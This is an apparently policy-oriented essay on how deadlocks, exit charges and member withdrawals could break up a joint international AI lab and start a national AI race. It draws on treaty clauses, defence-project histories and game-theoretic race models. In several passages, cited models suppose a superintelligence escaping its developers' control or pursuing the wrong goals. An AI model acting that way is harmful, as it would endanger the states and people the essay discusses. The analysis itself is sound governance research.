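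MacAskill's voting rules reduce this danger by letting the United States settle most disputes alone. He also recognizes that a joint project might be more bureaucratic than an American one and so fall behind competitors, though pooling resources could instead give it a larger lead. A long deadlock would make falling behind much more likely.

### How a deadlock uses up a lead

MacAskill wants the project to have a short monopoly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. With rivals close behind, the project would risk being overtaken whenever it stopped to examine a worrying model. A monopoly would also let it develop less dangerous uses first, ban the most dangerous ones and protect its model weights more easily.

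This is also why MacAskill wants much larger training runs. They would probably bring AGI sooner, but he would gladly accept that if developers gained more control, including the ability to stop and start. A lead over rivals gives the lab time to be careful, and a deadlock uses up that time. If the lab is nine months ahead and its members argue for seven, it has two months left to test a dangerous model before its rivals catch up.

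The planned size of the training runs gives a rough idea of how long the lead might be. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, rivals with a tenth of the lab's compute would match a frozen model after a year, and rivals with a third of it after a little less than six months. A seven-month deadlock would outlast the shorter lead and use up more than half of the longer one. Rivals that bought more chips in the meantime would catch up faster. Those that had relied on copying the lab might be slower, since it would be releasing nothing new.

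A deadlock is a poor substitute for a deliberate pause. The lab would pause deliberately when a model showed a dangerous ability, and its staff would use the time to investigate. A deadlock might instead begin with an argument over the site of a data centre, before any such model existed. Safety researchers could still use the time to study the lab's older models. But by the time the lab resumed training and built a dangerous model, its rivals might have caught up, leaving it no time to investigate.

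The lab can keep its lead during a deadlock if members disagree only about releasing a finished model, because it can still train the next one. But the lead improves safety only if the people in charge use it to proceed cautiously, and a government with a monopoly on AGI might prefer to use it to gain power.

### Middle powers far behind the frontier

EFAI has no lead over its competitors. Industry estimates cited by Chatham House put the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion, several hundred times EFAI's starting budget. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told Tom Reed in an interview that he thinks a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years.

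Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers have more to pool than this comparison suggests. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The middle powers' combined compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would require much more investment. Brookings also argues that middle powers can preserve meaningful choice in technology by acting together, although none can match the leaders alone. If both are right, a working joint lab is worth much more than a national program, which should make members patient.

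But most middle powers would compare the lab with buying or downloading a model, and a national program would be a distant third choice. In a Carnegie analysis, Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore focus on the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium", their term for how much better the leading models are than free or cheap ones. If the premium is small, a member can leave a stalled lab and download a model almost as good as the best. If it is large, the best models are worth buying, but their owners have more power over who gets them.

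Winter-Levy and colleagues call the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". They expect the United States to restrict access to the best systems in that world, especially as models acquire stronger cyber and military capabilities. A middle power could not then rely on a supplier, so even a second-rate joint model would have some value as insurance. They prefer leverage over the supply chain as protection, but a joint lab does not automatically give its members that leverage.

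Suppliers can also choose which members to approach. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington might see an independent group of middle powers as a security challenge and thwart it by making deals with individual countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a similar strategy, in which great powers trade exclusive access to AI for resources or manufacturing capacity. A deadlock would be a good time to make such an offer, because the supplier would need to win over only the most frustrated member.

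The United Arab Emirates has already made a deal of this kind, giving up its aim of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and investment in data centres, according to Chatham House. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI in June 2026, as reported in iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could give members of a stalled lab another reason to go elsewhere if it guaranteed access to the best models.

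A member that leaves to become a customer weakens the lab but doesn't start a race, because it isn't building a competing model. It has defected in the sense used here only if it also restarts or speeds up a national program. The remaining members may regret losing its money, but they have little reason to fear what it will do next.

Many governments also want a joint lab for reasons that would still hold if American models improved. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents the lab as a way to advance "sovereign" AI research, and Telecompaper describes it as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers. As those providers improve, European companies may depend on them more, which would make an independent alternative more valuable even if it is worse. Abecassis and colleagues also see an unmet demand for AI reliable enough for high-value industries.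 A lab that specialized in reliability would lose less each time an American company released a more capable model.

Chatham House thinks pooling resources works best when states face common threats, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline. EFAI's seven founders face a common threat because they all depend on foreign suppliers. But France and Germany may trust each other less after FCAS failed, and discipline will depend on what the lab's statutes allow the other members to do when one stops contributing.

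## What leaving costs, and what raising that cost does

The value of leaving, *L*, already accounts for exit costs, which are everything a member loses or must pay because it leaves. The founders of a joint AI lab can't do much about the speed of AI or the plans of outside developers, but they can make leaving more expensive by writing penalties into the treaty. Similar penalties helped keep Germany in the Eurofighter project in 1992, when its defence minister wanted to leave, but they did not make Germany a willing partner.

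### What a departing member loses

Money is the easiest exit cost to write into a treaty, which can require a departing member to keep paying for work it promised to fund. Without such a rule, the remaining members have to cover the shortfall or cancel the work. Money the departing member has already spent is not an exit cost, because staying wouldn't recover it either.

A departing member's construction debt shrinks as the member pays it off, but what a lab owes its staff tends to grow. According to the CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners*, CERN has long-term liabilities of about 7 billion Swiss francs for pensions and 3 billion for health insurance, which the member states' contributions must cover. If a state that paid a tenth of the budget left without settling its share, the others would have to cover about a billion francs more. CERN's management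 sent its members a paper on the subject, *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012).

A member that leaves also loses access to the lab's future models and to data centres in other countries. If it hosts a data centre, the other members may lose access to that one. A member that left EFAI, for example, could withdraw its share of the public computing time. These losses shrink over time because chips age quickly and a deadlocked lab produces no new models.

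A government can recall researchers it has lent to the lab, but not people the lab employs directly. CERN's staff, for example, may not take instructions from any government. Staff also settle near the lab, and the host of the ITER fusion project has to pay for an international school for their children. A government that leaves bears most of the loss, which grows as staff settle. A long deadlock may reverse this, since good researchers with no models to train will look for other jobs.

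Damage to reputation is harder to measure. In their 2025 book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that leaving an international organization damages a state's reputation and affects its cooperation with other states elsewhere. Some of these states may have been turning away from cooperation anyway, so the effect of the exit itself is hard to isolate. The damage also need not be permanent. Spain left CERN at the end of the 1960s and rejoined in 1983. A member of a stalled AI lab might damage its reputation less the longer it waited to leave, because after a year of deadlock it could plausibly blame the lab. The lab's own reputation would suffer too, because recruits and possible new members would wonder who would leave next.

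Finally, the remaining members may retaliate by refusing to sell the leaver chips or by shutting it out of other projects. Retaliation also harms the members that impose it. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying a former partner, for example, ASML would lose a customer. Governments usually become less willing to bear such losses as their anger fades and their companies complain, so a leaver that can withstand the first year or two of retaliation may avoid the rest.

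### Why know-how travels and power does not

Leaving an AI lab differs from leaving a fighter project because so much of the product is information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Splitting the weights among members could make them harder to take, but researchers would still remember which training methods worked. Those methods run on the same kinds of chips everywhere, whereas a fighter designer still needs factories, test ranges and hundreds of specialized suppliers. Petropoulos and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively few resources, as evidence that newcomers can still do well in AI.

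Chips are much harder to take. A single rack of Nvidia's 2024 generation weighs more than a tonne and draws about 120 kilowatts, so a government that took one would still need a site that could power it. New chips come from very few suppliers. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU's €30 billion plan for AI gigafactories still depends on American chips, and that the EU has committed only about €1 billion of the money.

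Power is even harder to replace, because it depends on land, transmission lines, substations and transformers. Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, calls grid capacity the bottleneck and cites a planned German data centre that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households. A country that leaves can't move a grid connection across a border and may wait years for a new one.

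A lab that wants to deter members from leaving therefore has to rely mostly on the threat of losing access to its compute. It could demand that a departing member delete its copies of the weights, but no state can prove that it has deleted every copy. The threat of losing compute holds members that have no large data centres of their own, but the members best able to start a rival program lose the least by leaving.

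### Withdrawal clauses in four treaties

Founders of a joint AI lab could borrow from several existing legal texts. The ITER Agreement, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), and CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) govern large scientific machines. The European Union's 2022 decision on Digital Infrastructure Consortia governs the legal form planned for EFAI. The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2024), governs the fighter project that Germany may join.

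| | Earliest exit | Notice | What the leaver still pays | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | After ten years, and never for the host | One to two years | Its full share of construction, plus decommissioning if it leaves during operation | The leaver keeps its licences; the host country gets the site |
| CERN | After seven years | One to two years | Its dues until it leaves, and any minimum period it accepted for a program | Any surplus goes to states that are still members |
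| EU consortium | The statutes decide | The statutes decide | The statutes decide; by default its liability for debts stops at its contributions | The statutes decide |
| GCAP | Any time, after consultation | 12 months | Its commitments until it leaves, and outstanding costs and claims afterwards | No rule for a leaver |

At ITER and CERN, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice, so the notice period varies. A state leaving CERN would remain a member for almost two years if it gave notice in early January, but for only one if it waited until late December.

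ITER's terms are the strictest. Its members have been free to leave since late 2017, but one that left now would still owe its full share of the cost of a reactor that is years from working. It would also keep its licences to use ITER's technology in public fusion research. An AI lab that copied these terms would make a departing member pay its full share of the hardware but let it keep using every model it had received.

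The ITER agreement also forbids the host to leave, which makes sense because the other members have paid for a reactor on its territory. If an AI lab had data centres in several countries, each would be a host, and under the same rule none of them could leave. In MacAskill's plan, that would include the United States.

CERN's rule on assets penalizes leaving only while the lab is doing well. A state that leaves before CERN dissolves gets none of the surplus, but it also avoids any deficit, which the remaining members must cover. If members of an AI lab expected it to fail with large debts, the same rule would give each of them a reason to leave before the others.

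CERN can offer states a limit on spending in return for staying. Two thirds of its members can set a minimum period for taking part in a program and cap what the program may spend in that time. Any participating state can then veto a change to either. States give up the option of leaving early but know the largest bill they could face, which might appeal to a finance ministry worried about the price of the next training run.

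The EU decision has no article on withdrawal. A consortium's statutes must include rules on voting and asset ownership and a procedure for changes in membership, but the Commission does not have to publish these parts. It must publish only the parts on name and seat, duration and winding up, liability, and tax status. EFAI could therefore start work without the public ever seeing its exit terms.

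France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, all founders of EFAI, already belong to a consortium for open digital infrastructure that they set up in 2025. The extract from its statutes in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) caps each member's liability at its contributions and divides any remaining assets in proportion to what members have paid in over the years, unless a successor takes them over. The extract does not cover how a member leaves.

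The founders could instead look to CLARIN ERIC, a related type of consortium that runs a European network for language research. The *Statutes of the CLARIN ERIC* normally bar members from leaving in the first five years. After that, a member must give a year's notice and meet its obligations before leaving. A five-year minimum would suit EFAI, whose founding companies and states have planned their contributions over the same period.

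GCAP is the easiest of these to leave, at least on paper. The partners first consult, and if one still wants to go, it leaves a year after giving notice unless they agree otherwise. During that year it is still a party to the convention, and new members need every party's consent. If Italy gave notice, it could apparently keep Germany from taking its place until it had left. Duties to protect classified information continue after a partner leaves.

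All these notice periods are very long for AI, because at the rate METR measured in November, the length of tasks that AI can do grows tenfold in a year. In a non-exclusive lab, a departing member could start training at once, so it would lose little besides its dues during the notice period. In an exclusive lab, it would have to obey the ban on large training runs until the notice expired, which could harm it more than any fine. It would also keep its access to the lab during the notice period and have a strong incentive to copy what it could.

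### The missing clause in Intelsat for AGI

The draft treaty that Forethought published with MacAskill's plan has no withdrawal clause. It doesn't set a notice period or specify what happens to a departing member's equity. MacAskill meant the text as a plain-English sketch, so the omission may not be deliberate.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must also give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers could argue for years about whether the founders of Intelsat for AGI had intended to allow withdrawal, particularly because the draft describes itself as an interim arrangement that could last until 2045.

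Most countries would nevertheless lose a lot by leaving under the draft. The project owns the models, so a country that leaves has no right to take them. The draft promises only members the right to buy frontier chips, which it defines as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, or anything better. A former member that then trained a large model without permission would no longer be in good standing, so it would lose its share of the profits, all AI-related trade, and the project's promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.

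These penalties would do little to keep the United States in the project, because it is home to Nvidia and would have half of the project's data centres on its soil. Declaring that a country is not in good standing is also a major decision, which the United States can veto, so it could restart a national program without resigning and block any punishment. The members that most need protection from an American departure would therefore face the heaviest penalties for leaving.

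### Germany and the Eurofighter

Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain agreed in 1988 to develop the Eurofighter together. By 1992 the Cold War was over and Germany was paying for reunification. Its new defence minister, Volker Rühe, wanted to replace the Eurofighter with a lighter, cheaper aircraft. But the partners had agreed on heavy penalties for any government that pulled out of development, and Rühe found that Germany would save little by leaving.

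So Germany renegotiated, and in December 1992 the four defence ministers agreed on a cheaper version, Eurofighter 2000, which let each air force leave out some equipment and postponed the aircraft's entry into service. Germany also cut its planned order from 250 aircraft to 140, but still wanted the third of the work that came with the original order. The other countries had cut their orders by less, so 140 aircraft would have justified only about 24% of the work. The argument continued until 1996, when Germany agreed to buy 40 more aircraft and accepted roughly 30%.

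Germany also stayed because many German jobs depended on the project and the alternatives would have required development money too. Still, the contrast with France suggests that the penalties mattered. France had left in 1985, three years before the development agreement, when it faced no comparable penalty and Dassault was already building a prototype of the Rafale. A state that doubts a project has good reason to leave before the expensive commitments begin. France had the same reason in 2026, when it judged nearly all its FCAS investment reusable.

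The Eurofighter eventually flew with all four air forces, so the penalties probably saved the partnership. But they applied only to leaving development, so Germany could still shrink its order and demand changes. Similarly, an unhappy member of an AI lab with a heavy exit charge might stay on paper but send second-rate staff and refuse to pay for a larger training run.

### What a charge buys

The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much time a lab gains by charging members who leave. A charge of 20 lowers the value of leaving from 40 to 20, so a settlement is worth 80 more than leaving instead of 60 more. The member loses 2 by waiting a month, so it now stays as long as the monthly chance of a settlement is above 2/80, or 2.5%. It leaves at the end of month 11 instead of month 7.

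| Exit charge | Departure of the original member | Departure of a member with a mature reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 7 | At once |
| 20 | Month 11 | Month 4 |
| 40 | Month 14 | Month 9 |
| 60 | Month 16 | Month 12 |

The last column shows a member whose national program makes leaving worth 70. A charge of 20 lowers that value to 50 and keeps the member in the joint lab for four months, which gives its partners at least some time to bargain.

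The extra months are useful only if the dispute ends during them. For the original member, the chance of a settlement before it leaves rises from 26% to 34%, so most labs in this position still lose the member. Further increases also add less time, because by then the member has almost concluded that the dispute is hopeless. The first 20 points delay its departure by four months, the next 20 by three and the 20 after that by two.

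An exit charge that falls over time can keep the member in the lab longer than a fixed charge. If the charge starts at 20 when the deadlock begins and drops by 1 a month, the original member stays for 16 months and pays 4 when it leaves. The member waits partly because the charge is falling, but its partners could mistake the waiting for patience.

### Exit threats as bargaining power

These calculations assume that the charge has no effect on the other side, which is probably wrong. The political scientist Jonathan Slapin studied threats to leave international organizations and federations in *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation* (2009). Such a threat gives a state bargaining power if its departure would hurt the other members but do little harm to the state itself. Raising exit costs makes the threat less credible.

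In the example, the member would refuse any settlement worth less than 40 to it, since it could leave instead. A charge of 20 would reduce the value of leaving to 20, so its opponent could offer it 25 and expect it to stay. For a member with a mature reserve, leaving would still be worth 50 after the same charge. An equal charge for everyone therefore preserves the gap between strong and weak members, and the weak ones may no longer be able to make a credible threat to leave.

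A member that is blocking a decision would also have less reason to compromise if it knew that the others could hardly afford to leave. Suppose the charge of 20 made it so unwilling to compromise that the monthly chance of settling a resolvable dispute fell from 10% to 5%. The original member initially sees a 50% chance that the dispute is resolvable, so the chance of a settlement in the first month is 2.5%. A settlement would add 80, so the expected gain from waiting that month is 2, exactly what the month costs. The member would have no reason to wait, so the charge would no longer encourage it to stay.

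The blocking member would also have to pay the charge if it left, which might make it more careful. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Exploitation seems the greater danger in a lab where one member could easily manage alone and the others could not.

### States that stay out and states that hide

A state deciding whether to join has to consider the deadlocks it might later be unable to escape. At the start of the deadlock in the example, following the best rule is worth 43.4 to the member without an exit charge and 29.6 with a charge of 20. For a state that thinks there is a 30% chance of such a deadlock, the charge makes membership worth about 4 points less. The state recovers some of that loss if the treaty gives the money to the members that stay, and every member benefits from having partners that are less likely to leave.

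States joined CERN and ITER even though the terms barred them from leaving for seven and ten years respectively, so strict terms don't always deter members. But neither project required its members to give up a technology on which their economies or armed forces might depend. An exclusive AI lab would, and the states with the strongest national programs would have the most to lose by signing. Their absence would also do the most damage, since a lab can't prevent a race among developers that never joined.

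A charge for leaving also encourages members to defect without resigning. Suppose a member that leaves openly pays 20, while one caught running a secret program pays 40. If hiding the program costs nothing, secrecy is cheaper on average whenever the member has a better than even chance of getting away with it. In practice hiding can be expensive, because neighbors and electricity companies notice a building that uses as much power as a city. The easiest cover would be a private company with its own good reason to build a large data centre.

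## How one departure can start a race

When a member leaves a joint AI lab, the remaining members must each pay a larger share of the budget for a lab that now has fewer chips and researchers. Each of them knows that its partners have made the same calculation and may be preparing to leave next. A prudent government will therefore put more money into its own reserve program, and its partners will notice the increase.

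### How the bill drives members out

Suppose five members, A to E, split a lab's budget of 100 equally, so each pays 20. A would pay up to 22 before preferring to leave, B up to 24, C up to 28, D up to 35 and E up to 60, so they all stay. Then A leaves over a deadlock, even though its share is still below its limit.

| Members left | Share of each | Limits of those left | Next to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
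| A, B, C, D, E | 20 | 22, 24, 28, 35, 60 | Nobody, until the deadlock |
| B, C, D, E | 25 | 24, 28, 35, 60 | B |
| C, D, E | 33 | 28, 35, 60 | C |
| D, E | 50 | 35, 60 | D |
| E | 100 | 60 | E |

B, C, D and E all leave because of the bill, even if they had no part in the original dispute. The lab would also collapse if any other member left first, because a share of 25 is above both A's limit and B's, and at least one of them would remain. But if B's limit were 25 instead of 24, the lab would survive A's departure with four members.

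The cascade depends heavily on the rule of equal shares. After A leaves, the other four would together pay up to 147 for a lab that costs 100. If B paid 20, C 22, D 25 and E 33, nobody would follow A. The lab could also survive losing B, since C, D and E would pay up to 123, but it could not then lose C, because D and E would pay only 95. But the members would have to agree on how to split the cost unequally just after failing to agree on something else. Each would have a reason to understate the most it would pay, and E would probably want more votes in return for paying more.

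Cutting the budget to 80 would keep each share at 20, but this helps only if the smaller lab is worth nearly as much to its members. If its value falls in proportion to the budget, B's limit drops to 19.2 and B leaves anyway. A frontier lab's value might fall even faster, because a model trained with four fifths of the compute may already be behind when it comes out.

If A must keep paying its 20 after it leaves, as ITER's rules would require for construction, no other member leaves while it pays. This gives the others time to agree on new shares or find a replacement for A. If they do neither, the cascade begins when the payments end. The payments don't remove suspicion, however. If B responded to A's departure by building up a national program, leaving would become more attractive to B. Once its limit fell from 24 to 19, B would leave even though its share had not changed.

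Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found a link between earlier withdrawals and later ones. This is consistent with one departure prompting others, but several members may also leave because the same thing has gone wrong for all of them.

### The NATO frigate

These explanations are hard to tell apart in the case of NFR-90, a frigate that eight NATO states planned to build together for the 1990s. The states were the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. Feasibility studies began in 1985, and in early 1988 Britain joined the next stage, project definition, at a cost of £100 million. According to History of War's *NFR90 Frigate*, each state approved only one stage at a time, and all work had to stop while they negotiated the next. Every member therefore had regular opportunities to leave.

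Britain seems to have been the first to leave NFR-90, in the autumn of 1989. Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, shows that by 30 October members of the House of Lords were asking what Britain would build instead. On 8 November a defence minister said Britain was most unlikely to license any design that might still emerge from NFR-90, so the project had apparently not ended yet. France and Italy also left that autumn. By early 1990 the United States, West Germany and Spain had left too, and the project was over.

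The six departures in about half a year may partly reflect disagreements about the ship that began long before anyone left. France wanted it to carry the French Exocet missile, while most of the others preferred the American Harpoon. The US Navy disliked a design built around a single mission. The departures also look like a cascade, since each navy that left took its orders with it, which presumably raised the cost for the rest.

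During 1989 the navies also had to choose an air-defence system. Britain, France and Italy picked a French-sponsored system, and the rival US-sponsored system became an American and Canadian project, according to U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments 1989* (1990). The same three states were the only ones to leave in the autumn. Incompatible needs therefore probably caused most of the departures, though rising costs may have hurried the last ones.

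Britain first said that it would replace its Type 42 destroyers with a national design, which could take up to ten years, whereas NFR-90 might have needed fifteen or more. But by July 1990 its officials were discussing a joint frigate with France (Hansard, 1990). In October the two countries' defence ministers said they were willing to develop a common ship, and Italy then joined them (U.S. Naval Institute, *New Horizons European Navies*, 1995). Germany, the Netherlands and Spain followed with a frigate program of their own (History of War, *Horizon Common New Generation Frigate*). In 1999 Britain also left the project with France and Italy, and built the Type 45 destroyer alone.

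The large project had broken up into smaller joint ones, much as the end of FCAS may leave Europe with three fighter programs instead of two. Like France and Germany after FCAS, these allies had no reason to race. Former members of an AI lab might also regroup if they still trusted one another. But Britain took most of a year to move from one frigate project to serious talks about the next, and during a similar gap an AI lab's former members would have to decide whether to train models on their own.

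### Whether the members want to race

A string of departures becomes a race only if the states that leave want to race, or think they must. Game theorists distinguish two situations that can look the same from outside. In an assurance game, or trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, while in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the others do.

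The table below shows what each outcome is worth to one of two states in an assurance game and in a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance game values come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at almost everything. The prisoner's dilemma values are the same except for one.

| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
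|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing if the other holds back (12 points instead of 10) and also if the other races (1 instead of 0). Promises and inspections can't remove this incentive unless they come with penalties or rewards. In the assurance game, a state that races alone gets 8 points less than if both hold back, so it races only if it fears that the other will.

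How much fear that takes depends on the values. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should hold back whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman think that mutual restraint is far better than a race, so states could trust each other even if they could verify very little.

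Trust is harder to maintain in a larger group. Suppose a single racer is enough to make restraint pointless, and a member thinks each of four other states is 90% likely to hold back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four hold back is 66%. At 80% each, it is only 41%. A member that needs at least a 50% chance to hold back itself would do so in the first case and race in the second. A single unexpected departure could easily lower its estimate for each state from 90% to 80%.

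It is disputed which game best describes an AI race between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, any state that pauses alone to work on safety becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so it can't show how much danger would make states stop.

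*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes that danger in a game where two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if losing control of the AI would be bad enough. If they worry about it less, both race, especially when they are almost equally advanced. In between, some combinations of values produce an assurance game, in which each state wants to pause only if the other does. With other combinations, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A small, frustrated member that left a cautious lab could be in the laggard's position.

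### What racing does to safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built one of the first formal models of how competition affects precautions. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Cutting precautions therefore makes a team more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

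How much safety teams give up depends on their enmity, which measures how much they mind losing. An enmity of 0 means a team doesn't care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. The table uses a maximum capability of 1.

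| Risk of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everybody knows all of them | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, everybody knows all of them | 42% | 67% |

Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But a bitter deadlock that broke up a lab could increase the number of teams and their enmity, and each usually raises the risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging groups to merge.

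The five teams draw their capabilities from the same range, which is unrealistic for most joint labs. If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap between the best team and the runner-up matters, and a leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions. Three tiny programs that broke away from a strong lab would therefore add almost no risk, but a departing member nearly as strong as the rest of the lab could add a lot.

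The table also suggests that complete ignorance of capabilities is safer than knowledge, but after a departure each state would at least know its own strength. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that public information about capabilities is usually less risky than information each state keeps to itself. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they discover that they are close. If a departing member's program is weak, everyone probably benefits from knowing it.

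A state that is behind can still be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled two states that can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they learn how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If the laggard is capable and very hostile to the leader, it cuts corners on safety to try to gain the advantage, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up. A member that left an AI lab after a bitter dispute, with a copy of the weights and a working data centre, could well be this second kind of laggard.

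Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a later stage, when two states are already racing and either could deploy a powerful AI first. Suppose the state that deploys first loses 10 by doing so and wins a prize worth 100 if the AI is safe. The AI has a 60% chance of being safe, and if it isn't, both states lose 200. The expected payoff is 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 for deploying first and −80 for letting the other state go first. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so.

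A worse disaster doesn't change this. If the harm were 1,000, deploying first would be worth −350 and being second −400, so going first would still be better by 50. The disaster harms both states equally whoever causes it, so it cancels out of the comparison.

The comparison changes if a state thinks its own AI would be safer. If it believes its rival's AI has a 50% chance of being safe, going first is better by 70 when a disaster counts as a loss of 200, and by 150 when it counts as a loss of 1,000. A state that fears disaster more is therefore more eager to deploy before a rival it considers careless. This could easily happen after a deadlock over safety thresholds, because a member that left in protest at its partners' recklessness would have the strongest reason to get ahead of them.

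Tan's result depends on each state being sure that the other will deploy if it holds back. Tan contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which looked at the choice before a race begins and found that restraint can be stable if the expected harm from AI that pursues the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of being first. The period just after a departure may therefore matter a great deal, because the remaining states have not yet concluded that a race is under way. Sharing the benefits would also help. In the example with equally safe AIs, neither state would gain by going first if the loser received at least 42% of them.

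### The case for deadlock as a brake

People who think AI is advancing too fast may welcome a deadlock in a joint lab, because the lab isn't training a more dangerous model and meanwhile safety research elsewhere can continue. Stopping a project with training runs as large as MacAskill wants might slow the most advanced work considerably.

If the lab breaks up, each national program will be smaller than the joint one. In the cascade example, no state ends up with a working lab, because a lab costs 100 and even E will pay only 60. Five states that could have trained a frontier model together might be unable to train one separately. This could be the usual result, because most middle powers have far too few chips to reach the frontier alone.

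Katzke and Futerman argue that even states able to race might refuse. They start from the racers' own assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI able to defeat a superpower could also destroy the state that built it if its developers lost control. If they kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to overthrow their own government. A rational state that understood this would prefer that nobody built such an AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

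This is a strong argument against starting a race, but it weakens once a state expects someone else to start one. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it built, and so a 10% chance of disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it put that chance below 10%. A state can believe that a race would be terrible for everyone and still enter it because a partner's departure has raised its estimate of the chance that others will race.

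The small size of the separate programs also does not guarantee safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe from AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

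Total spending could rise or fall when states break up a lab. Finance ministers might take the chance to save money, or alarmed governments might spend far more than before. Small programs are reassuring if none of them can reach a dangerous level of capability. If several can, dividing the money among them will probably make them less careful.

A stalled lab slows AI only if it is among the leaders, since outside rivals keep training. If the deadlock ends in a breakup, it may have delayed AI but added competitors. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two bitter rivals to three raises the risk from 50% to 67% when no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. Whether a year's delay is worth the added risk depends on how much safety research can achieve in that year.

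### When restraint survives a departure

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when competitors would slow down without a government forcing them to. They published the paper in September 2026, soon after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability rises at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

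The firms' behavior depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Hazard is the rate at which disasters strike, averaged in a particular way over a race. The model has two thresholds:

- Below a hazard of (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and can't sustain restraint.
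- Above a hazard of (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not.

Between the thresholds, either outcome can last. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research advances at 50% of the maximum speed of development, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If it advances at 90% of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger, because the firms give up less by keeping to the safe pace.

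In the middle range, a threat can keep both firms restrained. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other ever speeds up. In a joint lab, the same threat could keep members from leaving, but it could also turn a departure into a race. A race could even start by mistake, if a member left to save money and its partners thought it was restarting a frontier program.

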